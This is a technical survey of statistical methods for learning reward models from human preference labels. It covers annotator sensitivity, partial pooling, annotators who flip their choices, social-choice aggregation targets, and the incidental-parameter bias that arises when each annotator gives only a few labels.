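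$$I_{\theta\theta} - C\,I_{\delta\delta}^{-1}\,C^\top,$$

where $I_{\theta\theta}$ and $I_{\delta\delta}$ measure the information about each block when the other is known. Weak coupling is there to make the alternating steps converge. It isn't what makes the final estimate valid.

The subtracted term is the information lost because the sensitivities are unknown. Suppose two groups each give 400 labels on one pair of nearly equal answers, and both have sensitivity 1. If the analyst knows this, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.07. If the second group's sensitivity is unknown, its labels identify only the product of that sensitivity and the reward difference, so they don't improve the estimate and the standard error is 0.1. With many features, the second group's labels would still help to estimate the features' relative weights.

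### Confidence intervals and best-of-N

Liu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, their estimator has the same large-sample distribution as maximum likelihood, which lets them construct confidence intervals. In simulations with 200 to 600 labels, nominal 95% intervals covered the true parameters 95–96% of the time and the true rewards 92–95% of the time. The sensitivity model was correct in these simulations, so they don't test what happens when it is wrong.

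Separately, the intervals for comparing two answers are probably too wide. The errors in the two estimated rewards both come from the same estimate of $\theta$, so for similar answers they should largely cancel. Liu and colleagues instead treat them as independent because different language models wrote the answers. In one example, an estimated difference of 0.02 has an interval from −1.14 to 1.18. Across 805 prompts, the language model Zephyr had only six more significant wins than losses against the older Dolly.

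The best-of-N experiment tests whether accounting for uncertainty can improve decisions. A Mistral model wrote 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts. The usual rule picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, and the pessimistic rule picks the one whose interval has the highest lower bound. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, then scored the chosen answers. The pessimistic rule scored 0.7–2.2% higher at each of five values of N. When three variants that add a penalty are included, it scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons.

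Both rules used the same reward model, so the experiment supports caution about uncertain rewards but does not test whether modelling sensitivity helped. The reward model also looks weak. Under the usual rule, choosing among 128 candidates gave a lower score than choosing among 20 (244 against 253), which suggests that the extra candidates mostly added answers the model overrated.

### Partial pooling

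Traits may be a poor guide to how an individual judges. Raj instead gives every annotator their own parameters, and uses PRISM's ratings directly, without turning them into choices. A single reward model, trained on everybody's comparisons, supplies a score $\hat r$ for each answer. Each annotator then gets a calibration line,

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_k\,\hat r + \beta_k + \text{noise}.$$

The offset $\beta_k$ is high for generous annotators and low for strict ones. The slope $\alpha_k$ converts reward into rating points.

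A line fitted to six ratings is unreliable, and a single line for everybody ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each annotator's estimate moves towards the population mean and keeps a weight of

$$\omega_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_k}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true parameter across annotators and $V_k$ is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. The approach is called empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates $\tau^2$ from the data.

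On PRISM, the offsets have a variance of 115.7, and individual ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5. Suppose an annotator with six ratings appears to be 15 points more generous than average. Then $V_k = 23.5^2/6 = 92$ and $\omega_k = 115.7/207.7 = 0.56$, so the shrunken estimate is 8.4 points. With 46 ratings, about the PRISM average, $\omega_k$ is 0.91 and the estimate is 13.6 points. For annotators with six ratings, the typical error in the offset is 9.6 points without shrinkage, 10.8 if every annotator is assigned the population mean, and 7.2 with shrinkage.

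Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each, using five-fold cross-validation on each person's ratings. The error is the root mean square error on the 100-point scale.

| Calibration | Held-out error | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everybody (baseline) | 25.52 | – |
| One line per annotator | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| One line per annotator, shrunk | 23.33 | −8.58% |

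Most of the 8.58% reduction comes from fitting a separate line for each annotator, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 points. The reduction falls to 5.88% when the test ratings come from conversations left entirely out of the fit, which is closer to how a developer would use the method.

The improvement from calibration is weaker evidence for reward modelling than it looks. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, but offsets cancel when the same annotator's scores for two answers are compared. Adding the slope, which resembles an annotator's sensitivity, improves the reduction by only about one percentage point. Calibrating with an increasing line also can't change the order of two answers, so the share of pairs ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%. Calibration made predictions worse for 28% of annotators.

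The results raise a doubt about basing sensitivity on traits. Raj checked whether six characteristics, including age, education and English fluency, explained the fitted slopes and offsets. The only clear relationship was between gender and the offset, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance. Slope differs from sensitivity, since someone who uses the whole scale has a steep slope without being any better at ordering answers. Still, traits may miss most of what varies between people.

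Partial pooling assumes that annotators' true parameters vary around the population mean independently of what they judged. Annotator fixed effects and conditional likelihood avoid this assumption. How much partial pooling helps also depends on the shape of the data. Raj derived a formula that uses a short pilot to predict the improvement, and it was accurate to within 0.2 points on four sets of ratings. On MultiPref, where annotators chose between answers on a five-point scale, it predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

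### When the annotator model is wrong

If the annotator model is correct, no well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples than the joint fit. An orthogonal loss is generally less precise because it lets the nuisance be any function of annotator and context. If the annotator model is wrong, which approach is better depends on how the annotator's habit enters the log-odds.

The joint model handles differences in annotator sensitivity better. In the earlier case, where half the annotators are careful and half click at random, an orthogonal loss with an additive nuisance still estimates a true difference of 2 as 0.80. A model with a separate sensitivity for each annotator assigns the random clickers a value near 0 and recovers the true difference.

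The orthogonal loss has an advantage when annotators' habits are additive but their form is hard to guess. Suppose annotators report numerical differences, the true coefficient on the feature difference is 1, and the first-shown answer gains 0.8 on long prompts but 0.2 on short ones. The stronger system appears first more often on long prompts, so the feature difference averages 1.5 there and 0.5 on short prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 for each length. A joint model with a single position effect converges to a coefficient of 1.12, and more labels won't remove the bias. An orthogonal loss that uses prompt length would be within about 0.01 of the true coefficient even if both its nuisance estimates were off by 0.1. A joint model with separate position effects for long and short prompts would have no bias, but the analyst would have to think of including them.

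Liu and colleagues' model has no terms for position or personal taste, so either can bias its estimates in the ways described earlier. In *Dual Active Learning*, they also acknowledge that a fixed feature representation may systematically bias the reward if it can't express people's preferences.

None of these works compares an explicit annotator model with an orthogonal loss on real preferences. The small gains on faces and reading passages suggest that differences in sensitivity matter little in a screened workforce. They could matter more in an open crowd.

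Explicit annotator models can help decide whom to ask, which orthogonal losses cannot. *Dual Active Learning* selects the annotator and the comparison together, although its theory assumes the sensitivities are known. On the reading passages, Chen and colleagues reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost by choosing each annotator and comparison as they went along.

### Annotators who reverse their choices

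An annotator who consistently picks the worse answer is as informative as one who consistently picks the better answer, if the analyst knows which annotator is which. Annotators might reverse their choices out of malice or because they misread the instructions.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) let sensitivity be negative and learn it together with a neural reward model. They prove that if comparisons link all the items, and annotators are linked by pairs they have both judged, the data determine the rewards and sensitivities up to a shift and a common scale. Setting the largest absolute sensitivity to 1 fixes the size of that scale but not its sign. Changing the sign of every reward and sensitivity turns the reliable annotators into reversers but leaves all the probabilities the same. A language model trained on the reversed reward would learn to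 give the worst answers. The theorem also doesn't cover PRISM, because participants rated answers to their own prompts and so had no pairs in common.

Something other than the likelihood must determine the sign. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal sensitivities and all rewards at zero, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry update, in which the majority of annotators determines the sign. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one reverser, this starting point led to the right sign in all 200 runs, compared with 36% when the rewards started at large random values. With one reliable annotator and three reversers, it led to the wrong sign every time.

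A few trusted answers can replace the majority as the standard for judging annotators. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, annotators reported the true preference only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly when initialised with every annotator as perfectly accurate, and 90% when initialised with each annotator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested their method on simulated control tasks. In one, a robot arm learned from four simulated annotators, one of whom always reversed the true preference probabilities. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time with their method and almost never with standard training, which weighted all annotators equally. In another simulation, the method mostly ignored annotators who reversed only some of the time. None of these experiments used human labels, and it is unclear how many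 human annotators reverse their choices consistently enough for the correction to help.

The correction is dangerous when annotators disagree because they want different things, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that it could override legitimate minority views. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers by a reward margin of 1 and 30% prefer brief ones by the same margin. Ordinary training gives detailed answers a margin of 0.37, which reflects some of the disagreement. A model with signed sensitivities treats the 30% as if they reversed their labels, so it counts their votes for brevity as votes for detail and raises the margin to 1.

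## The case that disagreement belongs to the target

A method that counts a minority's votes for brief answers as votes for detailed ones treats a difference in preference as a labeling error. The same objection applies to any method that removes annotator effects. If annotators often differ because their values differ, an analyst who removes those differences is deciding whose preferences count, usually without saying so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

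Annotators often disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries. These annotators disagreed on 49% of pairs, and on 27% of pairs at least 30% of them went against the majority. Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

### One set of labels, two winners

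Suppose 65% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 35% prefer B by 2. Utility here means a person's own reward, in the log-odds units used so far. The average difference is

$$0.65\times 1-0.35\times 2=-0.05,$$

so B is slightly better on average. But the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks A is

$$0.65\,\sigma(1)+0.35\,\sigma(-2)=0.65\times0.731+0.35\times0.119=0.517.$$

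A pooled Bradley-Terry model therefore gives A a lead of 0.07. The minority cares twice as much, but doubling a preference from 1 to 2 only raises the chance of choosing the favourite from 73% to 88%.

Average utility and pooled choice are both well-defined targets. More labels won't bring them together, and orthogonality can't choose between them.

The figure of 2 units also rests on an assumption, because choices depend only on the product of sensitivity and preference. The minority may care twice as much as the majority, or they may care equally and choose more carefully, with a sensitivity of 2. On the second reading the average difference is $0.65-0.35=+0.30$, and A wins. Both readings fit the same labels, so an analyst who corrects for sensitivity as a nuisance favours A, while one who treats it as strength of feeling favours B.

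Other targets are possible. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses min-max regret, which makes the largest loss to any group as small as possible. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) aims for a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size, which here would mean giving answer A roughly 65% of the time.

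| Target | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators on each side | 65% to 35% | A |
| Pooled choices | 51.7% to 48.3% | A |
| Average utility, equal sensitivities | −0.05 | B |
| Average utility, minority's sensitivity set to 2 | +0.30 | A |
| Min-max regret, equal sensitivities | A costs the minority 2, B costs the majority 1 | B |

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model estimates when it is trained on pooled labels from people who differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind.

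Let $p(a,b)$ be the pooled probability that people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$, and let $\mathcal A$ be the set of possible answers. The Borda count, named after a voting rule, is an answer's average probability of winning:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in exactly this order. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, a penalty on large scores, and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. The reason is visible in the condition for the minimum of the loss, which for every answer $a$ is

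$$\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)+c\,\hat r(a)=\sum_b p(a,b),$$

where the penalty determines the constant $c>0$. The left side increases with $\hat r(a)$, so the answer with the higher average win rate gets the higher score.

This order matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The two can differ when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students. The chatbot stops mentioning the grants, which seriously harms the minority who need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that average utility is always better, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

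With three or more answers, the Borda count also depends on which rivals an answer meets. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a paper co-written by Ariel Procaccia, extend the result to DPO and give an example. Two equally large groups assign these rewards:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
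| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two answers appear equally often in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, DPO ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second, even with unlimited data. The choice of what to sample therefore changes the target, whereas in most estimation problems it affects only precision. Where users write their own prompts, each group also influences which comparisons exist.

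Shirali and colleagues checked how often sampling the options differently could change their Borda ranking, using 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and rewards estimated for each political group. It could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These were multiple-choice survey options, so the rate for chatbot answers may be quite different.

Pooled choices may not form a ranking. If three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a richer representation can expose more of these cycles, because the reward model can tell more answers apart. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of representation dimensions in tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot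 answers.

An analyst can estimate the disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model that information. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the bottom 1%, since scoring answers by the average of the same distributions gave 32.1%, worse than the standard model.

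### The sign estimator

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. An analyst who chooses average utility as the target therefore needs an additional assumption or more data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, add an assumption. They first show what goes wrong in ordinary training when rewards are linear and the feature differences $D$ are Gaussian. If $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s own reward weights, the fit points in the direction of

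$$E_k\big[w_k\theta_k\big],\qquad w_k=E_D\big[\sigma'(\theta_k^\top D)\big].$$

The weight $w_k$ is the average variance of the annotator's choices, so decisive annotators get less weight. For example, an annotator whose log-odds typically have size 4 gets a bit less than half the weight of one whose log-odds typically have size 1. The first annotator still has about 1.8 times as much influence as the second, compared with four times as much under average utility.

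The remedy is to change the loss. The sign estimator looks for the reward function that predicts the most choices correctly, regardless of how large the predicted differences are:

$$\max_r\;E\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big].$$

This works if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that each deviation is as likely as its mirror image. Pooling may then shrink a choice probability towards 50%, but can't move it past 50%. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities. For linear rewards, they prove that it also recovers the direction of the average weights, with an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

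The 65/35 example breaks the assumption because the deviations from the average aren't symmetric. The majority deviates by +1.05 and the minority by −1.95. The pooled probability has crossed 50%, and the sign estimator picks A, as Bradley-Terry does. The two methods always agree on a single pair, but they differ when one reward function has to fit many pairs at once.

The main experiment used 200 simulated personas based on long interviews with real Americans. GPT-4o-mini supplied each persona's probability of preferring one answer in 43,834 pairs. Aouad and colleagues fitted a utility vector to each persona, so they knew the true average vector. Ordinary training produced a vector 63° away from that average, while the sign estimator's was 41° away. The sign estimator also reduced disagreement with the average persona's preferences from about 13% to under 8%, although the personas didn't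 satisfy the symmetry assumption. It also beat a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicts preferences more accurately than standard training. This is useful evidence about predicting choices, but nobody observes average utility in real data, so only the simulations can test whether the method recovers it.

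### Using annotators' identities

Shirali and colleagues also aim for average reward, and they argue from the fact that comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an additive constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, an aggregate of the groups' rewards for an answer must be a weighted sum if its ranking of answers is to stay the same whatever those constants are.

The rule of helping the worst-off group shows the problem. Suppose the majority's rewards for A and B are 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0 and 2. Adding 5 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of its choices, but it makes the majority the worst-off group, so the rule picks A. Adding 5 to both of the majority's rewards instead makes the rule pick B. Min-max regret avoids this by comparing each answer with each group's favourite, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

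A weighted sum still needs information about who chose what. Shirali and colleagues propose two methods, depending on how much information there is.

The first needs only some pairs of labels known to come from the same person. It estimates how much people vary and corrects the DPO loss for this variance. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three groups, and the correction moved the policy towards the answers with the highest average reward. But the reversal in the 65/35 example comes from skewness rather than variance, because the smaller group feels more strongly. On that pair alone, the correction would increase A's lead from 0.07 to about 0.10.

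The second method needs a label from every group on every pair, and trains only on pairs where all groups agree. If the groups are equally large and follow Bradley-Terry, the odds of unanimity for A against unanimity for B are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is group $u$'s preference for A. The exponent is the number of groups times the average preference, so the unanimous cases reveal the average exactly.

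Unanimous votes can be extremely rare. For example, 20 equal groups can represent the 65/35 population, with 13 preferring A by 1 and 7 preferring B by 2. The exponent is 13 × 1 − 7 × 2 = −1, so 73% of unanimous votes favour B, the correct choice. But all 20 groups agree on only about one vote in 46 million.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any consistent loss that depends on the answers only through the policy and the reference model must discard every case of disagreement. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the data. This uses all the labels but requires more training and storage.

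The unanimous-vote loss was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. It raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct alignment. These figures don't reflect any harm from discarding data, because the simulation drew new votes on each pair until the groups agreed.

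Response times offer another way to recover average utility from anonymous choices, as Echenique and colleagues showed, provided that everyone is equally cautious.

### Comparing three answers at a time

A developer can't learn from average utility which preferences go together, such as whether people who like brief answers also like blunt ones. A system needs this information to infer a new user's tastes from a few choices. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that anonymous pairwise choices are not enough to learn it.

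They assume that the utilities of $n$ answers follow a multivariate normal distribution across people, with unknown means and covariances. For three or more answers, infinitely many sets of parameters produce the same pairwise probabilities. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations.

Asking people to pick the best of three answers solves the problem. Suppose two answers are near-duplicates that appeal to the same people, and the third answer's appeal is independent of theirs. Every pair still splits 50/50, but the third answer wins about half of the three-way contests, compared with 1/3 if all three were independent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine all the means and covariances, up to a shift and a scale that no choice data could identify.

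They also give an efficient algorithm. The number of three-way observations it needs grows like $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this growth. The guarantee also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three answers. Even in the best case, $\gamma=1/6$, that factor is over $10^{18}$, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many labels a real project would need.

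In the experiments, each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted that person's choice between two others. The table gives median accuracy in per cent.

| Data | No correlations | Correlations, from pairs | Correlations, from best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, strong correlations | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Simulated, random means and correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
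| Sushi, everyone ranks every item | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61 | 56 | 61 |

Three-way data clearly makes the correlated model usable, but on real data that model barely beats one with no correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average effects: some items are simply more popular. Nobody has yet shown how much correlations matter for chatbot answers. PRISM would be a reasonable place to look, because its side-by-side ratings contain three-way information that is lost when they are converted into separate pairs.

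### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Some disagreement doesn't belong to the target. An annotator who picks the first answer because it came first, or who clicks without reading, has made an error on almost any view of whose preferences should count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and argue that many labels don't express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion.

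Some of their examples are hard to explain by the annotators' values. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another annotator rated two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although only the technical wording differed. But the "Hello" ratings may be less erratic than they look, because PRISM participants saw several answers at once and the same greeting may have appeared alongside better answers on one occasion than on another.

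Ghafouri and colleagues then measured the effect of leaving out the less consistent raters. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that filtering flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half gave 17 prompts a different label, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so for 11. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, filtering out inconsistent raters flips about 11% of labels.

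The larger problem is that people who judge case by case can look inconsistent under the definition used. Inconsistency is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random. Someone who gives 5 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods therefore looks inconsistent, while someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 90 looks very consistent.

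The more inconsistent raters were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the noise is biased. It could equally mean that the filter removes people with more permissive values. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than consensus predictions, which would be surprising if the differences between raters were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

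### Would the annotator want it removed?

A better test than consistency is whether the annotator would, on reflection, want the quirk removed. Almost everyone would want the effects of display order, misclicks and fatigue removed, so these effects belong in the nuisance. The same is probably true of the reactor example, if the annotator reads both requests together.

An annotator's preference for long answers, captured by the coefficient $\lambda_k$, is part of the target if they find detail useful and want it counted, but a nuisance if they took length as a sign of effort and would change their mind after reading closely. Sensitivity is similarly ambiguous, because a firm choice may come from strong feeling or careful reading. Annotators can often say which case applies to them, but it can't be determined from the labels alone.

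Developers could run the test on a small sample by showing people their own conflicting labels and asking which they stand by. Repeated labels are fairly cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

The answers would still be imperfect, because people may invent a reason on the spot, and some will stand by a prejudice that a developer has good grounds to exclude. For an AI judge, the people whose reflection matters are those whose preferences it is meant to predict.

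The test also does not settle the 65/35 example, where neither group would want its preference removed. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice between such targets as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

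## Whether there are enough labels per annotator

Once a developer decides that a position effect is a nuisance parameter, the analyst has to estimate or remove it. Each annotator has their own position effect, and many annotators supply only a few labels. One approach is to fit a separate parameter for each annotator, called an annotator fixed effect, together with the reward. This assumes nothing about how position effects vary between annotators or whether they are related to the comparisons annotators see. But with few labels per annotator, it can bias the reward estimate more than ignoring position effects would.

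Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the incidental-parameter problem in 1948. Each new annotator adds labels but also a parameter, so the estimate of a typical annotator's position effect never improves. The errors in these estimates carry over into the estimate of the target, and recruiting more annotators doesn't remove them.

### Two labels per annotator

Suppose annotator $k$ judges two comparisons and has a personal position effect $\beta_k$. In comparison $t$, the log-odds of picking the first-shown answer are $\theta D_t+\beta_k$, where $D_t$ is the difference between the answers in a feature such as accuracy.

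Maximum likelihood sets $\beta_k$ to its best-fitting value at each $\theta$. If the annotator picked the same slot both times, the best-fitting $\beta_k$ is infinite ($+\infty$ for the first slot, $-\infty$ for the second) and predicts both labels perfectly whatever $\theta$ is. These annotators therefore don't affect the estimate of $\theta$.

For an annotator who picked the first slot exactly once, the fitted probabilities must add up to one:

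$$\sigma(\theta D_1+\beta_k)+\sigma(\theta D_2+\beta_k)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\beta_k=-\frac{\theta(D_1+D_2)}{2}.$$

With this value, the log-odds are $\theta(D_2-D_1)/2$ in comparison 2 and the negative of that in comparison 1. The likelihood of picking the first slot only in comparison 2 is therefore $\sigma\big(\theta(D_2-D_1)/2\big)^2$. Squaring a likelihood doesn't move its maximum, so the fit gives the same $\theta$ as if $\theta(D_2-D_1)/2$ were the log-odds that the single first-slot choice came in comparison 2.

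The true log-odds are twice as large. Among annotators who picked the first slot once, the probability that they did so in comparison 2 is

$$\frac{e^{\theta D_2+\beta_k}}{e^{\theta D_1+\beta_k}+e^{\theta D_2+\beta_k}}=\sigma\big(\theta(D_2-D_1)\big).$$

To match this probability, maximum likelihood has to set $\hat\theta=2\theta$.

For example, let $\theta=1$, $D_1=0$ and $D_2=1$, and suppose that half of 1,000 annotators have a position effect of $+1$ and half have $-1$. On average, 412 of them pick the first slot exactly once, 301 in comparison 2 and 111 in comparison 1. The log of $301/111$ is 1.0, the correct coefficient, but maximum likelihood gives 2.0. Ignoring the position effects would give 0.80, which is much closer to the correct value.

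### The conditional likelihood

The position effect cancelled from the true probability because the calculation considered only people who had picked the first slot once. The conditional logit estimator uses this as its likelihood. For an annotator with $T$ labels who picked the first slot $s$ times, the likelihood is

$$P(Y_1,\dots,Y_T\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\sum_t D_tY_t\big)}{\sum_{d:\,\sum_t d_t=s}\exp\big(\theta\sum_t D_td_t\big)},$$

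where the lower sum runs over every way of picking the first slot $s$ times in $T$ comparisons. In the example, this likelihood gives 1.0.

*Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) explains that the method needs no model of how the fixed effects are distributed. The fixed effects may also be correlated with the comparisons in any way. According to *Identification and Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2021), the estimator reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

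With two labels, the same idea works for a neural reward function. Let $a$ be the comparison where the annotator picked the first slot and $b$ the one where they picked the second. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\big[r(a_1)-r(a_2)\big]-\big[r(b_1)-r(b_2)\big]\Big),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the first-shown and second-shown answers in $a$, and likewise for $b$. Any constant preference for the first slot cancels between the brackets.

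The method discards 588 of the 1,000 annotators in the example, although they contribute nothing to maximum likelihood either. A large reward head is a more serious problem. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) points out that the estimate may not exist in a finite sample, and shows that a standard routine in the statistics package Stata can then return spurious results. A head with 4,096 weights could almost certainly predict all 412 informative outcomes perfectly, and its weights would then grow without limit. A penalty keeps them finite but brings back the regularisation bias that orthogonal losses are meant to reduce.

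### Three degrees of orthogonality

In *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models*, Bonhomme and colleagues derive the conditional likelihood and an orthogonal score from the same operation, a projection. As in Neyman's recipe, the analyst predicts the ordinary score for $\theta$ and keeps the residual.

In the model with personal position effects, the labels carry information about $\beta_k$ only through $s_k$, the number of times annotator $k$ picked the first slot. The degree of orthogonality depends on how flexibly the prediction can use $s_k$.

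| Orthogonality | Prediction of the score | Effect of a small error $e$ in $\beta_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Linear in $s_k$ | Of order $e^2$ |
| Order $q$ | Polynomial of degree $q$ in $s_k$ | Of order $e^{q+1}$ |
| Full | Any function of $s_k$ | None, whatever the size of $e$ |

First-order orthogonality is the Neyman orthogonality from the earlier sections. A more flexible prediction makes the score less sensitive to errors in $\beta_k$, but it also removes more of the information about $\theta$.

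With $T$ labels per annotator, $s_k$ can take only $T+1$ values, so a polynomial of degree $T$ can reproduce any function of it. Orthogonality of order $T$ is therefore full orthogonality, and the resulting score is exactly that of the conditional logit. When each annotator has two labels, second-order orthogonality is enough for full orthogonality.

First-order orthogonality is not enough. A position effect estimated from $T$ labels has an error of order $T^{-1/2}$, and the square of that error leaves a bias of order $1/T$, the same order as for maximum likelihood. Bonhomme and colleagues conclude that first-order orthogonality does not improve the order of the bias in this model, although it can change the bias's size and direction. In the 1,000-annotator example, if the analyst guesses that every position effect is zero, the first-order score gives 0.80, the same as ignoring position effects,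 while the second-order score gives 1.0.

Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2026), in *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models*, illustrate the failure with a problem from Neyman and Scott. In the annotator version of this problem, each person rates two answers of equal quality, and each rating is the person's level plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Maximum likelihood estimates $\sigma^2$ from the deviations around each person's average, and the estimate converges to $\sigma^2/2$.

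With two ratings per person, cross-fitting does not remove the bias in the estimate of $\sigma^2$, even though the ordinary score is already first-order orthogonal to the personal levels. Cross-fitting estimates each person's level from one rating and measures how far the other rating falls from it. The average squared distance between two noisy ratings is $2\sigma^2$, so the estimate is twice the truth, whereas without cross-fitting it is half. A second-order score gives $\sigma^2$ through the familiar correction of dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$.

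### A simulation with 1,000 units and five periods

In *Orthogonal Moments*, Bonhomme and colleagues compare the estimators in a logit model with 1,000 units (annotators) and five periods (labels). They draw the personal effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and vary $\theta$ from −2 to 2, simulating 1,000 datasets at each value. They use the first two labels to estimate the personal effect and the other three to estimate $\theta$. They drop units whose first two labels agree, which leaves about 40% of them.

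The plug-in estimate, which has no orthogonal correction, is too far from zero, and its bias grows with the size of $\theta$. The first-order estimate is biased towards zero. Second-order orthogonality removes almost all of the bias and performs about as well as the conditional logit. The third-order estimate is numerically the same as the conditional logit, as it should be with three labels.

This is a severe test of first-order orthogonality. Every remaining annotator picked each option once in the first two labels, so by the formula above their estimated effect is $-\hat\theta(D_1+D_2)/2$. Because the feature is either 0 or 1, each dataset can have only three different estimates, and none reflects the annotator's own tendency. With 50 labels per annotator, the first-order method would have much better estimates. However, the second-order method succeeded with these same poor estimates.

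### Ten thousand annotators with 50 labels each

If the score is orthogonal to order $q$, the error in the nuisance estimates must shrink faster than $n^{-1/(2(q+1))}$, where $n$ is the total number of labels. Setting $q = 1$ gives the earlier $n^{-1/4}$ condition. With $N$ annotators and $T$ labels each, this means $N$ must be small relative to $T^q$.

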